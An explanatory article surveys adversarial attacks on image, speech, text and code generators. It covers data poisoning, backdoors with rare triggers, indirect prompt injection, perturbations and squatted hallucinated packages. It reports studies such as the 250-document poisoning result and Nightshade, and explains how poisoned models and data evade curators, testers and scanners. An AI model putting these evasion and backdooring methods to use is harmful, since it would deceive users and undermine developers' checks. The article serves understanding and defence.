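# Adversarial manipulation of generative AI outputs: incorrect images, misleading audio, malicious links and insecure code

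## How generators work and where an attacker can reach them

Adversarial manipulation of generative AI means interfering with a generator, a model that produces new images, speech, text or code from a request, so that its output serves an attacker. The person harmed has nearly always made an innocent request. For example, a designer asks for a picture of a desk and gets one with a brand's logo on the laptop, or a programmer asks for a login page and gets code with a security flaw. The attacker need not be present at the time, because most of the work is done earlier, by tampering with the pictures and text that developers train on, copies of a model that other people download, or web pages that the model will read while answering.

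The study of such attacks, called adversarial machine learning, is older than generative AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, traces the first attacks through training data to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. An attacker has many more errors to choose from with a generator, which can produce many different wrong images or programs, than with a spam filter, which can only let spam through or block legitimate mail.

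### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 are all diffusion models, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as the leading approach to image generation. Developers train one by spoiling pictures and making a neural network work out the damage. The training program takes a captioned picture $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

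Here $\bar{\alpha}_t$ runs from nearly 1, where the picture is only slightly noisy, to nearly 0, where it is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number $t$ and the caption in numerical form, $C$, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its weights to shrink the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, C)\|^2$, the squared gap between the true noise and the prediction. Because the caption goes in with the picture, the network learns which visual features tend to accompany which words. It learns what a word should look like only from these captioned pictures, so anyone who can supply them can influence what it learns.

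Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure static. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the steps from the public code of FLUX.1, an image generator that the company Black Forest Labs introduced in August 2024:

1. Text encoders turn the prompt into lists of numbers. FLUX.1 has two: one gives a separate list for each word or part of a word, the other a single list for the whole prompt.
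2. The program draws random noise in a compressed "latent" space. For a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels this is a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 16 numbers each, about a twelfth as many numbers as the finished picture needs.
3. The denoiser runs over this grid again and again, guided each time by the encoded prompt, and each pass leaves it a little cleaner.
4. A decoder expands the clean grid into pixels.

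(FLUX.1 predicts a direction from noise towards picture instead of the noise itself, a difference that matters little here.) Many diffusion models add a trick called guidance. As Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, set it out, the program makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and then exaggerates the difference:

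$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + \eta\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, C) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)]$$

A larger $\eta$ makes the image follow the prompt more closely. It should also strengthen the effect of any false association that an attacker has planted for words in the prompt.

The division into encoder, denoiser and decoder has lasted through several generations of models. Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team behind the Qwen models, uses it in Qwen-Image-2.0, with a full vision-language model as the encoder. *Lens* (2026) adds a separate model in front that rewrites vague requests into detailed prompts. An operator can swap this model without retraining the image generator. An attacker can tamper with each part separately. The denoiser relies only on the encoder's output, so an attacker who alters the encoder or the rewriting model can change the picture without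 touching the denoiser.

Some image generators don't use diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the one OpenAI released in March 2025, which is built into its GPT-4o model. According to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, OpenAI calls this generator autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. Results from attacks on diffusion models may not carry over to it.

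### Speech, text and code

A speech generator takes the text to speak and, if it copies voices, a recording of the speaker. One part of the system breaks the text into sounds or short text fragments, and another converts the recording into numbers that represent the voice's pitch, timbre and accent. A central network combines the two and predicts the sound in compressed form, either as a spectrogram (a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment) or as a string of audio codes. A final network turns this into a waveform. Some systems predict the codes one after another. Others use diffusion, which removes noise step by step; *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists speech among the established uses of diffusion. Because the voice recording is also an input, a small change to it can alter the generated speech even when the text stays the same.

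Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given its context and what it has written so far. Context means everything the model reads for one answer: the request, open files, web pages, instructions and documents. The program picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats. For a context $c$, the probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

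$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Models generate code by the same procedure as other text. In the training sequence that Vassilev and colleagues give as an example, developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large amount of raw internet text, then on a much smaller set of answers to imitate, and finally on people's judgements of which answers are better. Nothing in the procedure checks web addresses or software names against a list of real ones. Developers can connect the model to a search engine, but the search results join the context as more tokens, regardless of who wrote them.

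### The vocabulary of attacks

Six terms cover most of what attackers do:

- Data poisoning: adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. Example: someone posts captioned photos of running shoes with the same small logo painted into each, on a site that dataset builders copy.
- Backdoor: hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Example: an image model draws dogs as dogs until one unusual character turns up in the prompt, and then draws cats.
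- Trigger: the word, character, sound, style or topic that sets off a backdoor. Example: the name of a holiday resort in a request for a poster.
- Payload: what the attacker wants in the output. Example: a scam address where the bank's help page should be.
- Perturbation: a small change to an image or sound, which people should miss but which affects a model. Example: faint speckling on a portrait that makes an editing model return a ruined face.
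- Indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in material the model reads, which it follows as if the user had given them. Example: white text on a white web page that tells a chatbot to recommend one shop.

A backdoor takes some engineering, because the model has to behave well the rest of the time. Lin and colleagues write the attacker's training goal for a diffusion model as a weighted sum:

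$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text trigger}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise trigger}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}$$

The first two terms push the model towards the payload when the trigger is in the prompt or in the starting noise. The third penalises any departure from the original model's output on ordinary requests. The noise trigger is of little use to an attacker who wants to reach ordinary users, because the user's own software normally draws the noise.

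A common backdoor trigger reaches more victims than a rare one, but it also gives more of them a chance to notice. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attack on a classifier requires control of both the training data and the later input, because someone has to put the trigger in that input. An attacker who can't write the victim's prompt needs a trigger that people will include on their own, such as a brand or a common topic. But the NIST glossary says that a trigger must be rare in normal use to avoid making people suspicious.

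### One request, five places to interfere

Suppose a shop owner asks a coding assistant for a script that shrinks the product photos on a website, and attaches a supplier's photo as a sample.

The first opportunity came long before, when the assistant's developers gathered their training data. An attacker can tamper with this data without access to the developers' computers by publishing something they will collect. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters requires about 11 trillion tokens of training text, far more than anyone could read. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Attackers can also influence later training stages that use answers or ratings from large numbers of people.

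Developers filter their training data. Qwen, for example, runs its raw image data through eight filters before the first stage of training, including ones that remove broken files, duplicates, indecent pictures and pairs whose caption and picture match poorly. None of the eight specifically targets deliberate tampering, but the caption-matching filter should catch crude poison, such as pictures of cats with "dog" in the caption. This gives an attacker good reason to use clean-label poison, a poisoned example whose picture and caption (or code and description) still appear to match.

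Many companies build their assistant from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights that others can download, instead of training a model from scratch. To exploit this, an attacker must be able to change the weights and then persuade people to use the altered model. For an openly released model, that takes some computing power and an account on a sharing site. The attacker has far more control than with data poisoning, because they run the training and can test the backdoor before release. Further training by the victim may not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues point to backdoors that survived both fine-tuning (extra training for a particular job) and safety training.

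LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to a model, make this easier still. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and stores only a correction to them, as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, a rank-16 correction takes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to Qiu and colleagues, platforms that host such adapters for image models judge their contents mainly by the uploader's description, tags and sample pictures. They are concerned about adapters that conceal copyrighted or sexual material or the likeness of a real person, but an uploader could also leave a backdoor out of the description.

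While answering, the assistant may look up an image library's documentation or open the files in the shop owner's project. An attacker may be able to write to something the assistant reads, such as the attacker's own web page or a file in a public code repository. NIST calls this capability "resource control", and it lets the attacker attempt an indirect prompt injection without access to the model. The attack works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so they cannot reliably separate the shop owner's request from the attacker's text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form.

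An attacker can also alter an input, such as a supplier's photo, but has to find a perturbation that works and get the altered file to the user. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the perturbation by measuring how a tiny change in each pixel shifts the output, adjusting the pixels in the useful direction, and repeating within a limit that keeps the change faint. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this white-box access, and uses "black-box" for cases where the attacker sees only the finished pictures. Closed models are harder to attack, but attackers can develop an input on an open model and try it on a closed one. NIST reports that this has worked with strings of text.

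The finished script may begin by downloading a package, which is ready-made software fetched by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask the model many similar questions, learn which invented names recur, and register a malicious package under one of them. This requires only ordinary use of the model and a registry account. The attack fits awkwardly into NIST's list of attacker capabilities for generative AI (control of training data, of the model or of resources it reads, and the ability to query it), because the malicious package never passes through the model.

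### Manipulation, misuse and error

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. An availability attack stops people from using the system, a privacy attack extracts information, and a misuse attack gets around restrictions set by the system's owner. The attacks on the shop owner are integrity violations, which make a system fail at its intended job and produce output that suits the attacker. The taxonomy lists data poisoning, backdoors and indirect prompt injection as integrity violations. Other surveys divide the field differently. Wei and colleagues, for example, put perturbed inputs under robustness and backdoors under safety.

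In misuse, the user is the attacker. Someone who words a prompt to get forbidden pictures from an image model receives what they asked for, and the harm falls on other people. Vassilev and colleagues write that in many cases of indirect prompt injection, "it is the primary user of the model who is harmed". The technique alone doesn't show whether the user is the attacker or the victim. A backdoor can insert an advertisement into an unsuspecting user's picture, but it can also help a user get past a safety filter, which is the danger Lin and colleagues emphasise for diffusion models.

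Generators produce extra fingers, misquote sources and write insecure code without any attacker involved, and NIST leaves plain inaccuracy out of its taxonomy. An invented package name starts as an ordinary error and becomes part of an attack when somebody registers the name with malicious code behind it. Users often can't tell error from attack, since a wrong link looks the same whether a scammer planted it or the model made it up. Telling them apart usually requires comparing the model with an untampered copy, or finding the poisoned data or the planted page.

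## Why the changes are hard to notice

Anyone who notices an attack on a generator can usually stop it. Dataset builders delete pictures that look tampered with, companies withdraw models that misbehave in testing, and users discard odd answers and ask again. So the attacker needs the payload to appear and everything else to look normal. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker as wanting a high attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the payload) when the trigger is present, and unchanged behavior when it is absent.

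This is a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\max\ \Pr(\text{payload}\mid\text{trigger})\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x')\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ Q(M)-Q(M')\le\delta$$

Here $x$ is an original picture, recording or document, $x'$ is the altered version, and $d$ measures how different the two look or sound. The untampered model is $M$, the tampered one is $M'$, and $Q$ measures how well a model does on ordinary requests. The attacker sets $\epsilon$ low enough that people miss the change, and $\delta$ low enough that any drop in quality could pass for chance. *MirageBackdoor* (2026), an attack that leaves a model's reasoning sound but its final answer wrong, limits the loss of accuracy in this way and also caps the poisoned share of the training data. For diffusion models, Lin and colleagues use a weighted sum, which sets no hard limit.

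Not every attacker faces both constraints. Perturbing a single photo doesn't change the model, so its performance on clean inputs can't drop. An attacker who uploads a tampered checkpoint doesn't have to show anyone the training data, but the model must still pass other people's tests. Depending on the route, an attack may have to get past the people who assemble the data, those who test the model, the user, and automatic scanners.

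### Getting past the data curators

Curators of web text rely on filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a stranger's web page would get through. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, swapped planted comments for real ones in their own copies, and ran the result through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters:

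$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

About one in 750 attempts succeeded, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage this. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, which the researchers don't consider meaningfully different from the rate for altered pages. The filters score a whole page for language and quality, so one plausible comment barely changes the score.

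For pictures, attackers usually state the limit $\epsilon$ as a pixel distance. *ATAAT* (2026), on models that control robots, caps the change to any one pixel, written $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. The L2 distance, also common, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. Neither matches human eyesight very well. Brightening a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels by 10 levels out of 255 gives an L2 distance of about 8,900, yet few people would notice without the original beside it. Adding a black square of 15 by 15 pixels to a white wall is immediately obvious, but gives a distance of only about 6,600.

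Attackers therefore add measures of perceptual similarity. One of these, LPIPS, runs the original and altered pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the features it detects, such as edges and textures. *InkDrop* (2026), which hides triggers in small synthetic datasets, penalises both L2 distance and LPIPS to help the changes escape human observers and anomaly detectors. *VAGUEGAN* (2025), an attack on image generators, combines a pixel-distance penalty with one on abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which would otherwise show up as a checkerboard pattern. All these measures compare a picture with its original, but a curator normally has only the altered copy, so the attacker's job is easier than one would expect from the scores.

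### Getting past the testers

Testers of an image generator judge large batches of its output. The standard quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), extracts features from thousands of real and generated pictures and compares their averages $\mu$ and their spreads $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better. To check whether pictures match their prompts, testers use CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. The CLIP score is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions. Both scores are averages, so a payload in a handful of pictures barely changes them.

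Lin and colleagues tested five attacks that make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a cat in place of a dog when the trigger is present. On ordinary prompts, four of the tampered models had FIDs between 17.7 and 19.3 and got 83–84% of the requested details right, as scored by the language model GPT-4o. The fifth had an FID of 38 and got 71% of the details right, so a tester would have a reasonable chance of catching it. It probably did worse because the attack changed more of the model's weights.

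Coding tests run a model's short programs on prepared inputs and check whether the answers are right. The usual score, pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one of $k$ attempts passes. Insecure programs often pass. For example, a login function can accept the right passwords and reject the wrong ones while still letting an intruder run commands on the database. A backdoor that plants such a flaw could leave the score unchanged even if the test contained the backdoor's trigger.

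Poisoned models can score about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of command-line models with up to 4 billion parameters, so that a trigger made them download and run an attacker's script. After the first stage of training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. At the end of training, they produced exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a similar result in medicine. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a language model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

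### Getting past users and scanners

The user sees one output, usually once, and has nothing to compare it with. With sound, the attacker can also exploit the limits of hearing. A loud tone makes it harder to hear quieter sounds at nearby frequencies and moments. This effect is called masking, and MP3 compression uses it to throw away detail that listeners wouldn't miss. For a recording $x$, the masking threshold $\theta_x(t,f)$ is the level below which an added sound at time $t$ and frequency $f$ should be inaudible. The attacker keeps the power of the perturbation under it everywhere:

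$$P_\delta(t,f)\le\theta_x(t,f)\quad\text{for all } t,f$$

The perturbation can be fairly strong during a drum beat but must be nearly silent during a pause. The threshold of audibility comes from a model of typical hearing, so some listeners may still hear something.

Automatic scanners search data, weights, prompts or outputs for signs of tampering. Alber and colleagues built a scanner that checks a model's medical statements against a database of known facts. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall), missing about one in twelve. Its warnings were correct 81.3% of the time (its precision), so nearly one in five was false.

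An attacker can download a public scanner and test attacks against it. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) observes that backdoor attacks have developed alongside the defences against them. But testing against a defence doesn't always help the attacker. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback from the data filters, the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often.

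### The odds of finding a rare trigger

Suppose one test prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the payload appears every time, and the tester recognises it. The chance of finding the backdoor with $n$ random prompts is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

For 1,000 prompts this comes to 9.5%. To have a 95% chance, the tester needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 30{,}000$$

If a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts and always produces the payload, testers need about 30,000 randomly chosen prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. If the trigger produces the payload only one time in ten, they need about 300,000. A chatbot that receives a million such prompts a day would deliver the payload about 100 times a day if the trigger always produced it. A test of 1,000 prompts that finds no payload rules out, with 95% confidence, only triggers that always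 work and occur more often than about once in 330 prompts.

Random testing is very unlikely to find a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, such as the run of ten unusual punctuation marks in one of Hu and colleagues' experiments. Their other trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular company. These paths look harmless and occur naturally on that company's computers, but a general test of command-line skills is unlikely to include one. On such a test, the poisoned models produced the payload in 0.0% of samples.

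Testers can improve their odds by choosing prompts that an attacker would care about, such as questions about banks or well-known brands. How much a nearly correct guess at the trigger helps depends on the backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted some that did not respond to similar-looking strings, so a close guess would not have revealed them. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor worked equally well on paths that were absent from the poisoned data, which gives a tester more ways to find it by chance.

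### Why the payload has to look ordinary

Even if the trigger is rare, some users will eventually get the payload, and many payloads that work well in experiments would then fail because users would notice them. Someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat will try again. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the method that made such swaps most often did so in 96.8% of pictures but kept only 5.5% of the other details in the prompt. A different attack, which adds a small image to one corner, succeeded 99.6% of the time and preserved about 90% of the details. A user is much more likely to keep that picture, especially if the addition looks like a plausible logo. Similarly, a malicious link is harder to notice if it resembles the bank's real address, and insecure code is harder to notice if it runs and does its job.

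Ordinary wording also helps poisoned text survive when developers prepare training data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this step on pages with several kinds of planted text and found that it removed most of the strange strings but left most of the fluent text. Random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, while fluent claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%. When they planted harmful answers together with an odd trigger word, the answers survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%.

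The way an attacker phrases the poison can matter as much as the payload. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison: fake conversations in which the model obeys the trigger, and ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, that only state the rule. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model poisoned with documents produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% for the one poisoned with conversations. The documents are also harder to filter because they lack the formatting of a chat transcript.

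### How little poison is enough

A small amount of poisoned training data is easier to hide. Researchers used to describe the dose as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published a direct test of this. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

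Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, they had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results (how unpredictable the text was). An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

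The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the data in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate.

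The result has limits. Gibberish is about the easiest payload to notice, and Anthropic cautions in its account of the study that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety rules. Anthropic also argues that attackers' main obstacle is getting documents into the training set at all, which fits the 190,000 pages implied by Graf and colleagues' estimate. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A related backdoor, which switched the model's language, slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

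A year later, Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors lasted through three stages of clean training, including reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, and were stronger in larger models. But they reached the 92.7% success rate by poisoning 0.1% of the training data, about 100 million tokens. When they used the rare punctuation trigger and about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the amount in the 2025 study, the payload appeared on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So a few hundred documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish but far too few for a reliable attack that is more useful to an attacker.

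Other experiments found that planted behaviours do not always survive further training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences disabled a backdoor that the researchers had planted during fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model a bias towards certain companies, and ordinary instruction training cut the shift from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The evidence on how much poisoned data an attack needs is also mixed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, and 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Image generators differ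 because even a huge dataset may contain few pictures of any one concept, so a small number of poisoned ones can have a large effect.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer might test a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that this test can make unsafe data look safe. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 answers contained only numbers. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these examples never answered in German.

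They then added 100,000 similar lists, which the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The fine-tuned model responded in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training doesn't explain this, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned examples the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training favours small adjustments, and the task is a much larger part of each example than a name is, so the model links German to the task. Ordinary chat prompts contain no number lists, and the backdoor stays silent. The clean examples show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In a simple regression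 model, the share $L$ of the behaviour that carries over to chat prompts with the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$, from 0 to 1, is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx3\%$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. The formula is only a sketch. For instance, it doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned examples.

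The number lists work only if the model that generates them and the model trained on them start from the same weights, which would restrict a real attacker. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without that condition. They used a white patch as the trigger and "7" as the payload in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Among patched digits from untouched classes, the share misclassified as 7 rose from 9.8% to 60.5% after they added clean examples.

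The clean data usually has to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. An attacker could presumably supply matching clean examples too, since these are harmless on their own. Apart from the digit network, they only fine-tuned two small language models, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs in large models or in training from scratch. As a possible defence, they suggest removing anything that marks where data came from, such as a template or tag used by only one source, before mixing it with the rest, but they have not tested this.

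## Image generators trained on poisoned pictures

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can spoil a single subject in an image generator, such as dogs, with far fewer poisoned pictures than earlier attacks suggested. Researchers had generally assumed that image generators were too large to poison. Attacks on image classifiers, which only sort pictures into categories, usually had to corrupt 5% to 20% of the training data, which would mean at least 30 million pictures for a generator trained on 600 million. The *Nightshade* attack does not depend on a rare trigger, so anyone who asks the poisoned model for a dog is likely to get a cat or a malformed animal.

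### Few pictures per subject

Shan and colleagues counted how often each noun appears in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures that many developers train on. More than 92% of the nouns appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures each, or 0.04% of the collection. "Dog" appeared with 0.1% of the pictures, "dragon" with 0.049% and "alien" with 0.0087%, or about 52,000 pictures. The researchers call this concept sparsity. A model also learns what dogs look like from pictures of puppies and huskies, so they repeated the count with related words grouped together. Over 92% of concepts still had less than 0.2% of the pictures. To change what a model draws for a word, an attacker therefore mainly has to outweigh the pictures related to that word.

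The researchers first tested the crudest kind of poison, mislabelled pictures such as cats captioned as dogs. They trained a small generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures and attacked 121 objects and art styles. On average, 2,260 of the training pictures were related to each one. Human raters judged that 82% of the resulting images failed to show the requested subject with 500 mislabelled pictures, and 98% with 1,000. The researchers also took three already trained models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) and continued training them on 100,000 new pictures plus the poison. The failure rate for these models was about 85% with 750 mislabelled pictures and above 90% with 1,000.

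In Shan and colleagues' test, a filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of the mislabelled pictures, but it also flagged 10% of clean ones. The attacker also can't choose which pictures a web crawler will collect, so it helps the attacker if a few poisoned pictures are enough.

### How Nightshade makes each picture count

Ordinary dog pictures differ in breed, pose, background and caption, so their effects on a model's weights partly cancel out. Nightshade's poisoned pictures are much more consistent, because their captions concentrate on the word "dog" and they all push the model towards the same wrong subject, such as cats. The attacker creates the cat pictures by giving an image generator the prompt "a photo of a cat", so they are close to what such models already represent as a typical cat.

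Generated cats with dog captions would still be easy to catch. Nightshade therefore starts with a real photo of a dog, $x$, and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model's image encoder treat it like one of the generated cats, $x_a$:

$$\min_\delta\ \|F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\|^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-p,\ 0\big)$$

The encoder $F$ turns a picture into the compressed numbers on which the generator trains. The second term penalises visible changes beyond a limit $p$. A person checking the data sees a dog captioned as a dog, but the generator receives that caption with numbers close to those for a cat, so it learns to draw cats when someone asks for dogs. Making one poisoned picture took 94 seconds on a single graphics card.

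About 50 of these poisoned pictures caused failure rates of 70–80%, and 200 caused rates above 84% on all four models. Unpoisoned models failed less than 8% of the time. The perturbation mainly disguises the poison, whose strength seems to come mostly from the consistency of the pictures. When Shan and colleagues made poison with Glaze, an earlier tool that also perturbs pictures, they needed about 800 samples, roughly as many as with plain mislabelling.

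The caption-matching filter found only 47% of the Nightshade pictures while flagging 10% of clean ones. It relies on broad features that the perturbation barely changes, so a poisoned picture of a dog still matches its caption. Removing the pictures it caught lowered the attack's success by less than 4%, because the remaining ones were enough for the attack to work. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one didn't help much either, because the captioning model also labelled the pictures as dogs.

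The damage spreads to related words, so a user can't avoid a poisoned "dog" concept by asking for a "puppy". Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept at a time in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures. The failure rate was 85% for the concept itself, 76% for the concepts closest to it in meaning, 22% for more distant ones and 5% for unrelated ones, which is no worse than in a clean model. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled requests for paintings by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan, even though those prompts didn't mention fantasy.

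These failure rates count any picture that doesn't show the requested subject. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found Nightshade less flexible than the rates suggest. When they asked a poisoned model for a dog playing in a pool, it drew the one cat picture the attacker had used as a target, without the pool. The effect faded when they used a variety of cat pictures as targets. Shan and colleagues did get one model, poisoned for both "dog" and "fantasy art", to draw a cat in an impressionist style, so the results may depend on the setup. If Jang and colleagues are right, though, users would soon notice that something was wrong with the model.

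### How much clean data the poison had to beat

The claim that 100 pictures can poison a model trained on hundreds of millions needs qualifying, because in the tests on finished models the poison was mixed with only 100,000 new pictures. If "dog" is as common there as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 100 of those were captioned as dogs, roughly one for each poisoned picture. The finished models had already learned from an average of 986,000 pictures related to each concept, yet this did not protect them. But a company that updates its model with 50 million new pictures would dilute the poison far more.

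Shan and colleagues found that when a model is trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed for a 90% failure rate rises in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept. On average, it was about 2% of the related clean pictures, or about 45 for a concept with 2,260. If the same ratio held, a concept with 986,000 clean pictures would require nearly 20,000 poisoned ones. A large group of artists could produce that many, but it would take far more work than uploading 100. In language models, by contrast, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant gibberish regardless of model size.

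The damage largely persisted through later training. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on a further 200,000 clean ones.

Shan and colleagues also attacked 250 concepts at once, with 100 poisoned pictures for each. Stable Diffusion XL got worse at everything, including subjects that nobody had attacked, and its FID score rose from 15.0 to 39.6 (lower is better). If this test used the same 100,000 clean pictures as the others, the 25,000 poisoned pictures made up a fifth of the new data, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that use few poisoned pictures.

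### A protection for artists, and how to remove it

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app for artists, who downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. A website can ask crawlers not to collect its pictures for training, but a crawler can ignore the request, and the owner usually can't tell. Nightshade is meant to make ignoring the request costly. Glaze, from the same developers, protects an artist's individual style. In Scientific American's example, a model trained on Glazed pictures might interpret a bubbly, cartoonish style as something like Picasso's cubism.

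A vandal could use Nightshade in the same way as an illustrator, and someone who asks the resulting model for a dog would get equally bad results. Whether the poisoning counts as an attack depends largely on whether the developer had any right to the pictures. The same is true of tools that remove the poison. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool as a "depoisoning attack" because it defeats a protection, but a developer worried about sabotage would call it a defence.

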